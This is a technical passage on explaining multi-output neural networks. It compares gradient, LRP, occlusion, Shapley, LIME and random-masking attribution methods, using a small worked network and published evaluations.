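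The drawback is that the probability's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If both inputs double, the logit map for A doubles to (0, 12), but the probability map falls to about (−0.003, 0.005). Integrated Gradients is affected much less because it includes points near the baseline, where the probability is still close to 0.5. Its scores for A add up to 0.48, the rise in the probability from 0.5 to 0.98.

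Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend using probabilities but allow logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. They note that during training, a feature's effect on the loss depends on the gradient of only one probability, that of the correct class, but on the gradients of all the logits. They also argue, as does *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), that a hidden term common to all the logits can distort logit gradients.

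Their advice is the opposite of what *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found in practice for both the Grad-CAM group and path methods. A theoretical preference for one target or the other is therefore weak guidance for a particular network.

Several targets avoid both the common term and the shrinking gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues explain logits but subtract the average contribution over all classes, as in the table's second row. Another option is to explain the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient contrasts the classes as SGLRP does but without the scale factor that can vanish.

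Lerma and Lucas suggest using the logarithm of the probability instead, and report that this barely changed their Grad-CAM heatmaps. A large change would be unlikely because, for a given input, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Since p is a single positive number, it cancels when the software rescales the heatmap.

### Noise, saturation and the baseline

Gradient maps of deep networks are speckled for the same reason as LRP-0 maps. On Inception V3, an image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle but requires choosing a noise level, which Koenen and Wright express as a fraction of the inputs' range. The map doesn't change if the noise is too weak, and it describes the network's behaviour on inputs quite unlike the original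 if the noise is too strong. In the small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 barely changes the gradient.

Gradients can also miss inputs that matter when a function saturates. Consider 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at x1 = x2 = 1. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if either input drops to zero, so both derivatives are zero even though the inputs produced the result. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both assign 0.5 to each input. In a network with several heads, a trunk unit that is switched off has a derivative of zero for every output, so all the gradient maps lose the same information.

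Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule deal poorly with features that only matter in combination. When a network computes min(x1, x2) with a ReLU, both methods give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule called RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately and gives each input half the credit in this example. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues more broadly that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features.

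Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rule on a network with shared layers and three outputs. They generated DNA sequences containing the binding motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One output had to detect GATA1, another TAL1, and the third both. Because they had inserted the motifs, they knew what each map should mark. Guided Backpropagation times the input gave TAL1 motifs positive scores even for the GATA1 output. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave TAL1 no positive score for the output that requires both motifs. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The task was small and simulated, but few tests of gradient methods involve several heads.

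Every method that multiplies by the input depends on the reference point from which the input is measured. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this with two networks that make identical predictions for handwritten digits, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels coded from −1 to 0. Plain gradients are the same for both networks, but Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differ, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. Using a black image as the baseline for both networks removes the difference for Integrated Gradients.

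In the small network, starting Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) changes the map for B from (4, −2) to (0, −1). Input x1 gets zero attribution because it equals its baseline value, although it is the only input that supports B. Both heads output 3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). A baseline that is neutral for one output may not be neutral for another, and using a different baseline for each head would make their maps hard to compare.

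Axioms do not settle the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that several sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but that each already assumes a straight path. One option is to average over many baselines drawn from the data, as Expected Gradients does. Another is to treat the baseline as part of the question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, by Higgs, Jones and colleagues, describes a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of 0 °C, the attributions for 2022 covered the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline was the 1850–1880 average, they highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans, where the warming since then had mattered most to the prediction.

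### Comparisons on forecasting networks

Higgs and colleagues also compared the methods on a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs. It forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos, a short time ahead. They computed the maps for each output separately and correlated the methods' signed scores over 500 points:

| Pair of methods | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input and LRP-ε | 0.95 |
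| Gradient × Input and LRP-γ | 0.95 |
| Gradient × Input and the z⁺-rule | 0.68 |
| Plain gradient and the Gradient × Input/LRP group | −0.08 to 0.02 |

The near-zero correlations confirm that a rate and a contribution differ, even in a network this small. The figure for LRP-γ probably overstates its similarity to Gradient × Input in general, because the configuration that Higgs and colleagues describe applies the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule to only one layer each and LRP-ε to all the others. They also used an ε of 0.1, which may be why the correlation for LRP-ε is not perfect.

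Summing the maps' absolute values over the three outputs made the variable y appear to be the most important input. The separate Integrated Gradients and Shapley value maps for each output showed that this was largely due to y's influence on one output, the future value of z.

Weather networks have too many outputs to give each a separate attribution map, so researchers reduce the forecast to one number before the backward pass. Meteorologists have long computed the same kind of gradient for physics-based models, so researchers can check the networks' gradients against those. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons, which had mixed results. In 2025, Baño-Medina and colleagues explained the kinetic energy of a cyclone over the Bay of Biscay and found that a neural network and a physical model were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. In 2026, Tian and colleagues found that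 GraphCast, a graph network for weather forecasting, overestimated the sensitivity to moisture by a factor of about ten. Its gradients were numerically exact, so the error came from what the network had learned, not from the explanation.

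## Perturbation methods on several outputs

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights or activations. Every run on an altered input returns the values of all the heads, so one set of runs can explain every output.

With two inputs and a baseline of zero, the small network has only four possible runs:

```
Inputs kept     (x1, x2)     h1    h2      A     B
none            (0, 0)       0     0       0     0
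x1 only         (1, 0)       2     0       2     2
x2 only         (0, 2)       2     2       6    −2
both            (1, 2)       4     1       6     2
```

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and scores it by how much the chosen output falls. Replacing x1 leaves A at 6 and lowers B from 2 to −2, while replacing x2 lowers A from 6 to 2 and leaves B at 2. The maps are therefore (0, 4) for A and (4, 0) for B.

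The LRP-0 maps are (0, 6) and (4, −2), so the two methods agree about x1 but not about x2. The ReLU in h2 causes the difference. Removing x2 lowers the sum inside h2 from 1 to −1, but the activation stops at 0, so it falls by 1 instead of 2. If the activation could fall to −1, A would drop by 6 and B would rise by 2, matching the LRP-0 scores.

Occlusion scores need not add up to the output. Here they total 4 for both heads, although head A outputs 6 and head B outputs 2. Occlusion can also miss features that substitute for each other, because removing only one of them leaves the output unchanged. Gradients can miss features in a similar way when a function is saturated.

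For images, people usually occlude patches instead of single pixels. For text, they can delete a word or replace it with a baseline. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, call the first omission and the second occlusion. They also remove runs of several words and score each word by the average change over all the runs that contain it.

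### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among the players. In attribution, the features are the players. One starts from the baseline, restores the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

```
Order            A               credit (x1, x2)    B                credit (x1, x2)
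x2, then x1      0 → 6 → 6       (0, 6)             0 → −2 → 2       (4, −2)
x1, then x2      0 → 2 → 6       (2, 4)             0 → 2 → 2        (2, 0)
Average                          (1, 5)                              (3, −1)
```

The first order reproduces the LRP-0 maps because h2 is active as soon as x2 is restored. In the second order, h2 stays inactive until x2 is restored. The Shapley values average the results from the two orders. Unlike occlusion scores, they always add up to the change from the baseline, which is 6 for A and 2 for B.

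For d features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. An exact calculation needs all 2^d combinations, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, so it is feasible only for a small number of features.

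The simplest approximation averages over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another, called Kernel SHAP. It runs the network on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. A combination that keeps k of the d features has the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k)·k·(d − k)),

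where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the model to match the output at those two points.

For head A, the coefficients must therefore add up to 6. Based on the single-feature runs alone, they would be 2 for x1 and 6 for x2. These add up to 8, so the best fit subtracts 1 from each and gives (1, 5). For B, they would be 2 and −2, and the fit adds 1 to each to reach the required total of 2, which gives (3, −1). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than averaging over sampled feature orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100 features.

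### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fit a linear model, but choose the weights differently. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Remove random selections of parts, greying them out in an image, and run the network on each altered input.
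3. Weight each run by how close the altered input is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of parts to the chosen output. Its coefficients are the scores.

Suppose that in the small network the original input has a weight of 1, each run with one input missing has a weight of 1/4, and the run with both missing has a weight of 1/16. LIME's maps are then (0.4, 4.4) for A and (3.6, −0.4) for B. The maps approach the occlusion maps as the weights of the altered inputs shrink towards zero. They match the Shapley values if all the weights are equal, but only because there are two inputs.

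Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. For a photograph, they show the ten most important superpixels for each of the three highest-scoring classes. The same altered photographs can be used for all three classes, and only the superpixel selection and the linear fit have to be repeated. The linear model can fit one output better than another. With equal weights, it accounts for 96 percent of the variance in A over the four runs but only 91 percent in B.

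The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", a prediction that no set of superpixels can explain.

Many text networks are sensitive to word order, so Poerner and colleagues developed a variant that samples 3,000 short passages of one to six consecutive words. One version uses only the name of the winning class, so it works when a service returns nothing else, but it gives no useful information about a label that never wins.

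### Random masking

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darken random parts of an image. They generate small grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them by a random amount. The network then classifies each masked image. A pixel's score is

Σ f(x·M)·M_i / (N·p),

where f is the chosen output, M_i is the mask's value at pixel i, N is the number of masks and p is the average mask value. If the masks are strictly on or off, the score estimates the average output when the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

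"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" includes an example in which ResNet-50 detected both a sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" marked the black sheep, and the map for "sheep" marked the white ones. The paper also applies RISE to an image-captioning network, with separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

In the small network, averaging over the runs in which each input is present gives scores of (4, 6) for A and (2, 0) for B. An input with no effect would score the average output, which is 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so x2's score of 0 for B is below average and is evidence against B. Subtracting the average over the runs without the input gives (1, 5) for A and (3, −1) for B, which again equal the Shapley values because there are only two inputs.

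All the maps for the small network answer different questions:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 6) | (4, −2) | What does each input add if the active hidden units stay the same? |
| Occlusion | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | How far would the output fall if only this input were missing? |
| Shapley value | (1, 5) | (3, −1) | What does this input add on average as inputs return in every order? |
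| LIME | (0.4, 4.4) | (3.6, −0.4) | What is this input's coefficient in the best linear model near the original? |
| RISE | (4, 6) | (2, 0) | How high is the output on average when this input is present? |

Occlusion is suited to finding out what happens if one sensor fails, while Shapley values are better for dividing a risk score among its causes. In this network, the LRP-0 map equals the gradient times the input, so unlike the other two methods, it shows how to lower B slightly from its present value.

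### Random masking for detectors

An object detector has no fixed output for "the dog on the left", because masking the image can change the number, order and position of its boxes. D-RISE, the detector version by Petsiuk and colleagues, therefore searches each masked image for the box most similar to the one being explained. Similarity is the product of three numbers:

- the overlap of the two boxes, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together
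- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities
- the new box's objectness score (the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all), if the detector provides one.

The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks. The detector processes each masked image only once, however many boxes the user wants to explain. With 5,000 masks, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a V100 GPU.

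D-RISE can explain why a detector missed an object, since the user can specify any box and label as the target. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE, when adapted to detectors, mainly explain the class, whereas D-RISE also explains the position. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes on a scan with one nodule. D-RISE produced separate maps for the correct and false boxes, while the other methods tested explained both together.

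Multiplying the three numbers hides which of them changed. For example, a mask that halves the overlap gets the same weight as one that halves the class similarity. Keeping the numbers separate would give one map for position and another for class from the same runs.

### Reusing the runs

Once the outputs of all the runs are stored, one can explain a new combination of them without running the network again. The difference A − B is 4 for the original input, 8 without x1 and 0 without x2, so its occlusion map is (−4, 4). This is also the map for A minus the map for B, because occlusion scores are linear in the outputs. So are Shapley values and RISE scores. (LIME's selection of parts and D-RISE's search for the best box are not linear.)

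We can use the same runs to explain nonlinear functions of the outputs. For example, applying softmax to each row of the table of four runs gives probabilities for A of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9997 and 0.982. The Shapley values for the probability of A are then (−0.009, 0.491). With LRP, the user must instead choose how to convert the probability into starting relevance, and different choices give different maps.

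Even when the heads share runs, each may need its own map. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) study whether a Shapley method could treat a vector of outputs jointly. They apply the four standard axioms to whole vectors: scores must add up to the change in every output, features with identical effects must get identical scores, a feature with no effect must get zero, and the scores for a combination of games must be the same combination of the individual games' scores. They prove that the only method satisfying all four computes the ordinary Shapley values of each output separately.

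The proof breaks the problem into simple games in which a group of features produces one unit of one output, and only when all of them are present. Features outside the group get zero, and those inside it share the unit equally. No credit can pass to another output because each output's scores must add up to its own change. The theorem allows a map for A − B or for a weighted sum of heads, since each of these is a new scalar. It rules out methods that, for instance, give x1 extra credit for A because it contributed to B.

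Biccari and colleagues also trained a network with a shared trunk to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex from metabolic and clinical data on 15,931 people. They compared its approximate Shapley values with those from three separately trained networks. The rank correlation between the two sets of overall feature importances was 0.95 for age, 0.90 for the risk score and 0.86 for sex. The shared network took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 for the other three, but predicted age slightly less well.

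These correlations compare averages over many people, so they don't show that individual explanations agree. The theorem doesn't predict such agreement either, because it applies to the outputs of one network, not to two different networks. Biccari and colleagues offer no new way to estimate the values, and they list as an open problem how to use correlations between outputs to reduce sampling error.

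### Cost by number of inputs and outputs

The table shows how many passes are needed for the music dataset cal500, which has 68 attributes and 174 labels, and for an image with 50,000 pixels and ten classes.

| Method | Passes for d inputs and K outputs | Music | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward, K backward | 1 + 174 | 1 + 10 |
| Occlusion | d + 1 forward | 69 | 50,001 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | 100·(d − 1) + 2 forward | 6,702 | About 5 million |
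| Shapley values, exact | 2^d forward | About 3·10^20 | Out of reach |
| Random masking, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Occlusion therefore takes less computation than LRP for the music network, particularly as a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass. For the image, LRP takes far less. Coarser occlusion narrows the gap. For its comparisons, RISE used a window 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 positions on an image 224 pixels wide. The resulting map is blurred, and LRP still needs only 11 passes.

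The number of masks in RISE does not formally depend on the number of inputs, but finer masks need more runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used grids of 7 by 7 cells for classifiers, with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. For detectors they mostly used 16 by 16 cells, and 30 by 30 cells produced more speckled maps.

Batching reduces the computing time but not the number of forward passes. Perturbed inputs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Forward passes also need less memory when the activations do not have to be stored for a backward pass. For the very large images used in pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends batching, parallel processing and coarser masks.

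LRP can also process several outputs together. Koenen and Wright report that their package computes the maps for several outputs at once, while the Python packages they tested take one output at a time. As the number of outputs grew, their package was as fast as or faster than the PyTorch packages for rule-based methods on fully connected networks. When they instead added layers to networks with one output, it was 10 to 15 times slower than two of the PyTorch packages. The number of passes is therefore only a rough guide to running time.

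### Sampling error across heads

Occlusion gives the same map every time, but sampling methods do not. If three of four sampled orders happen to begin with x2, the estimated Shapley values are (0.5, 5.5) for A and (3.5, −1.5) for B, instead of (1, 5) and (3, −1). The errors for A and B have opposite signs because the two heads depend on h2 in opposite ways.

Such errors carry over into combinations of outputs. The estimate for A + B is exact at (4, 4), but the estimate for A − B is (−3, 7) instead of (−2, 6). Using the same samples for all heads therefore makes a contrast more accurate if the heads respond alike and less accurate if they respond in opposite ways. The number of samples should be large enough for the noisiest output to be explained.

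RISE also gives noisy scores for outputs with a large offset. With 4,000 on-off masks, a given pixel is visible in about 2,000, but this number typically varies by about 32, or 1.6 percent. The formula divides by the expected number rather than the actual one, so if head B gave a temperature in kelvin, the offset of 273 would add random errors of about 4 kelvin to the scores, more than most of the effects in this example. Dividing by the actual number removes this error.

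Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, warning that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. Repeating the sampling with a different random seed is a simple check for sampling noise.

### Correlated features

Removing one feature and keeping another can produce inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose half of the training inputs are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 2). Then (1, 0) and (0, 2) never occur, but occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline both use the model's outputs at these two points to explain its output at (1, 2).

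Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the average prediction given those features. Computing this average is difficult, so their sampling methods assume that the features are independent and fill in the missing ones from the data, whatever the known features are. The two versions give very different maps:

| Treatment of missing features | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
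| Drawn independently from the data | (0.5, 2.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Drawn to fit the known features | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the second version, knowing x1 is enough to know x2, so both inputs carry the same information and get the same credit. The network is never run on an impossible input, but the map no longer shows that x2 lowers B at this point, and its proportions no longer show which head it explains. Independent replacement reveals more about how the network uses its inputs, provided that the network behaves reliably on unusual combinations.

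*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* lists another option, which is to draw the missing values from inputs that produce particular network outputs. For example, to find out why an image classifier labelled a picture "dog" rather than "wolf", one could take replacements from pictures that it labels "wolf". However, each such contrast needs its own runs, so the same runs can no longer be used for all outputs.

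### Masked images and the choice of baseline

Blacked-out patches are unlike anything in most photographs, and networks may react to the patches themselves. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture masked, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter masked, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original content.

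The bias can affect each output differently. If any black patch makes a picture look more like a crossword puzzle, an occlusion map for "crossword puzzle" will show every patch of the original picture as evidence against that class. Under softmax, a higher score for "crossword puzzle" also lowers the probability of "dog", so patches of empty background may seem to support "dog". Explaining the logit for "dog" instead of its probability avoids this effect, but the logit for "crossword puzzle" is still biased.

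Jain and colleagues also made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different baseline colours. The most important regions agreed little more between colours than between random explanations. A vision transformer allows a cleaner solution. It processes an image as a set of patches, so one can leave patches out instead of painting over them. With patches left out, its predictions remained stable or changed to related classes.

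Retraining convolutional networks with half of the patches removed made their predictions more stable. But retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original. RISE uses smooth masks to reduce the artificial evidence created by sharp edges, but the darkened regions remain unnatural.

As with Integrated Gradients, a baseline can suit one head better than another. As x2 falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0, with x1 unchanged, A falls from 6 to 3 to 2, while B goes from 2 to 3 and back to 2. With a baseline of 0, occlusion gives x2 a score of 4 for A and 0 for B. With a baseline of 1, the scores are 3 and −1. The zero baseline hides x2's influence on B because the ReLU switches off halfway and the two changes cancel. Running several baselines and recording all the outputs would reveal such cases, but each additional baseline would require another set of forward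 passes.

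## Testing whether a map belongs to its output

When Gu and colleagues made z⁺ maps for "zebra" and "African elephant", both maps marked both animals. Both animals affected the network, so both maps would have passed a test of whether the marked inputs are important, which is all that most published tests check. Detecting the problem requires testing whether the marked inputs matter more to the chosen output than to the others.

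### Removal curves for each head

A feature-removal test replaces inputs one at a time, from highest to lowest relevance in the map, and plots the network's output against the number of inputs replaced. If the map is faithful, the curve falls faster than it does when inputs are replaced in random order. In a network with several heads, the result also depends on which output is plotted.

Suppose that A and B in the small network are two labels, that the network predicts a label when its score is above zero, and that both labels are correct. Setting each map's top-ranked input to zero has these effects:

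| Map that sets the order | Input removed | Fall in A | Fall in B | Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 map for A | x2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-0 map for B | x1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

Removing the inputs that a map ranks first lowers the output of that map's own head and leaves the other head unchanged. The Hamming loss that Bello and colleagues recorded doesn't show this, because it pools the errors on both labels. It can't even be relied on to pick the correct map for A. A map that ranked x1 first would get the better score, 0.5, because the network loses label B when x1 is removed, while the correct map would score 0.

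A multi-output test should therefore record every head after each removal. The most useful comparison is down a column of the table: A falls by 4 when its own map sets the order and by 0 when B's map does. This compares A only with A, so the heads' units don't matter. It also allows for heads that rely on the same inputs, because their maps should then have similar effects. If a method gives every output the same map, all the rows are identical. (Logits suit this test better than softmax probabilities, which compete.)

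Arras and colleagues ran a removal test in which the other outputs matter indirectly. Their LSTM sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy. They started with the words most relevant to the true class in correctly classified sentences, and with the least relevant in misclassified ones. Removing the least relevant words should remove the evidence against the true class and correct the prediction. The scores below are scaled so that random removal gets 0 and occlusion of the class probability gets 100.

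| Method | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal at each gate | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, half to the signal and half to the gate | −3 | 3 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Occlusion has an unfair advantage here because it scores words by doing almost exactly what the test does. Its two versions are nearly equal on correctly classified sentences, but the logit version is only half as good at correcting misclassified ones. To correct a misclassification, the true class has to overtake another class, and the true class's logit contains no information about the others. LRP also started from the logit and got almost the same score. Starting it from a contrast between classes would probably have helped, but Arras and colleagues didn't try that.

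### Joined documents

Removing words leaves broken sentences, which may affect the network in ways unrelated to the missing words. Poerner and colleagues avoided this by building inputs that contain several classes. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A network then classified each joined document, and the explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked most relevant to the predicted class came from an original document of that class.

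The test doesn't require human annotation, which can be misleading. In a collection of posts from 20 newsgroups, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname Kolstad are in the electronics group, so a network probably learns to associate the name with electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant in one post where the human annotator had not.

Poerner and colleagues trained five networks on the newsgroup posts: two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), two faster relatives of these (QGRU and QLSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN). LIMSSE is their variant of LIME that samples short passages. The scores are the fraction of hits:

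| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, fitted to logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| LRP-ε | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
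| Length of the gradient | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

LRP-ε and Gradient × Input tie on the CNN, as expected, since the two methods are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks. LRP is ahead by 0.03 to 0.20 on the other networks, which multiply signals by gates. The length of the gradient does not show whether a word counts for or against the class, and it is barely better than chance on the LSTM.

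Contrast also affected the same test on Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative. On the CNN, LRP and Gradient × Input both scored 0.86 when explaining the logit, but Gradient × Input scored 0.95 when explaining the probability. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a network with only two classes has little need to keep them separate, so some of the evidence for one class ends up in the other's logit. With 20 classes the order reversed, and explaining the logit scored 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the probability.

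These inputs are well suited to testing whether maps belong to their outputs, but the scoring covers only the predicted class, so a method that marked that class's words in every map would do just as well. Poerner and colleagues also dropped the 14 to 20 percent of joined newsgroup posts whose predicted class matched none of the sentences. A stricter test would make a map for every class in the document and check that each map's top word falls in a sentence of that class. For LRP, this would take only one more backward pass per class.

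The ranking of methods also depends on the task. In another experiment, networks predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, so the subject should be the most relevant word. LRP found the subject in 86 to 91 percent of cases. LIMSSE found it in only 62 to 67 percent, about the same as always choosing the word before the verb, because its passages of at most six words often don't reach from the subject to the verb.

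### Image grids

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used the grid pointing game, the image version of this idea. They arranged four ImageNet pictures of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The score for a class is the fraction of the map's positive attribution that lies in that class's picture. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

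They also compared methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, an easier task than tracing an output back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the comparison to deeper networks and added LRP. The pattern was similar across seven image classifiers:

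| Method | At the pixels | Middle layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε near the output, z⁺-rule below | High | High | High |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Near chance | Better | High |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | High |
| Occlusion | Lowest of the three layers | Better | Best |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

At the last layer, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM. Their poor results at the input pixels come largely from speckle. An Integrated Gradients map computed through the whole network became more accurate than Grad-CAM at the last layer when it was blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide. Blurring Gradient × Input helped only in networks without batch normalisation.

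LRP's lead depends on which rules it uses. Rao and colleagues tried the γ-rule in the convolutional layers with γ from 0 to 0.25, as well as the z⁺-rule, its limit for large γ. The pixel maps were poor with γ at 0.01 or below. Rao and colleagues think larger values work because they suppress negative contributions, so relevance keeps the sign it had near the output as it propagates back towards the input. But the score counts only positive attribution, so it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out the negative contributions in those layers.

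A grid is a valid test only if the other three pictures give no support to the class. This condition can fail when two pictures in the grid show different breeds of dog, because the network may use fur in one as evidence for the breed in the other. A map that marks both dogs could then be correct.

Testing on photographs that naturally contain several classes avoids the need for an artificial grid. Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored every labelled class in each Pascal VOC picture separately, about 15,000 class-image pairs, on a network trained with several labels per picture. For objects whose bounding box covered at most a quarter of the picture, the best composite put 31 percent of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 24 percent for LRP-0, 16 percent for the z⁺-rule and 10 percent for a uniform map. The maps for different labels have to highlight different places in the same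 picture, so this is better evidence that they are specific to their labels than a test of the top class alone.

The scoring method can greatly affect how attribution methods compare. A pointing game usually counts a hit if any pixel with the map's highest value lies on the object. LIME and Kernel SHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so they may have hundreds or thousands of chances to hit. In a recent comparison, *Playing the network backward* found that choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of their advantage on ImageNet images. When every map was averaged over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, LRP-γ and AttnLRP scored highest on a vision transformer, and LRP-γ and Grad-CAM were among the highest-scoring methods on ResNet-50.

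### Separate heads for separate pictures

To identify attributions that are certainly wrong, Rao and colleagues changed the grid test so that the four pictures passed through the convolutional layers separately and each connected only to its own classification head. A head's map should therefore be blank on the other three pictures. They also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right pictures, to catch methods that mark a class wherever it appears.

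Grad-CAM failed this test. Suppose one channel detects dogs and has an activation of 4 at both dogs. The derivative of the top-left head's output with respect to this channel is 1 at the head's own dog and 0 at the other three positions. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.25 and multiplies every activation by this average, so both dogs score 1, even though the other dog can't affect the head. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, so the head's own dog scores 4 and the other scores 0.

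Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP were nearly perfect, as expected, since no signal passes backward through a missing connection. Occlusion also did well. RISE was inconsistent because its random masks often cover parts of several pictures at once, so a disconnected picture can receive some of the attribution.

This is the closest these image tests come to a network with separate task heads, but the heads are copies of one classifier and share the trunk's weights, not its activations. In an ordinary multi-task network, every head may use every pixel, so no part of the map has to be blank. Rao and colleagues also point out that the test can't show whether the attribution within the right picture is correct.

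LRP can fail even this kind of test if someone writes the same function differently. Suppose the small network has a third input, x3 = 1, which two new hidden units copy. Head A gives these units weights of 5 and −5, so they cancel and x3 has no influence on A. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and assigns x3 a relevance of 5/11 · 6 = 2.73, nearly half of A's output. LRP-0 assigns it 5 − 5 = 0. Rao and colleagues warn of this weakness in the z⁺-rule, which produced their best-scoring maps.

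### Tasks with known answers

In simple arithmetic, the correct attribution is known in advance. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to read a sequence of numbers and either add two marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. All the relevance should go to the two numbers. In subtraction, the second number's relevance should be the negative of its value, a correlation of −1. They averaged the results over 50 trained networks per task:

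| Method | Relevance on the two numbers, addition | Relevance on the two numbers, subtraction | Correlation with the subtracted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all relevance to the signal at each gate | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| Gradient × Input | 99.7% | 98.3% | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | −0.69 |
| LRP, half to the signal and half to the gate | 54.1% | 42.3% | −0.29 |

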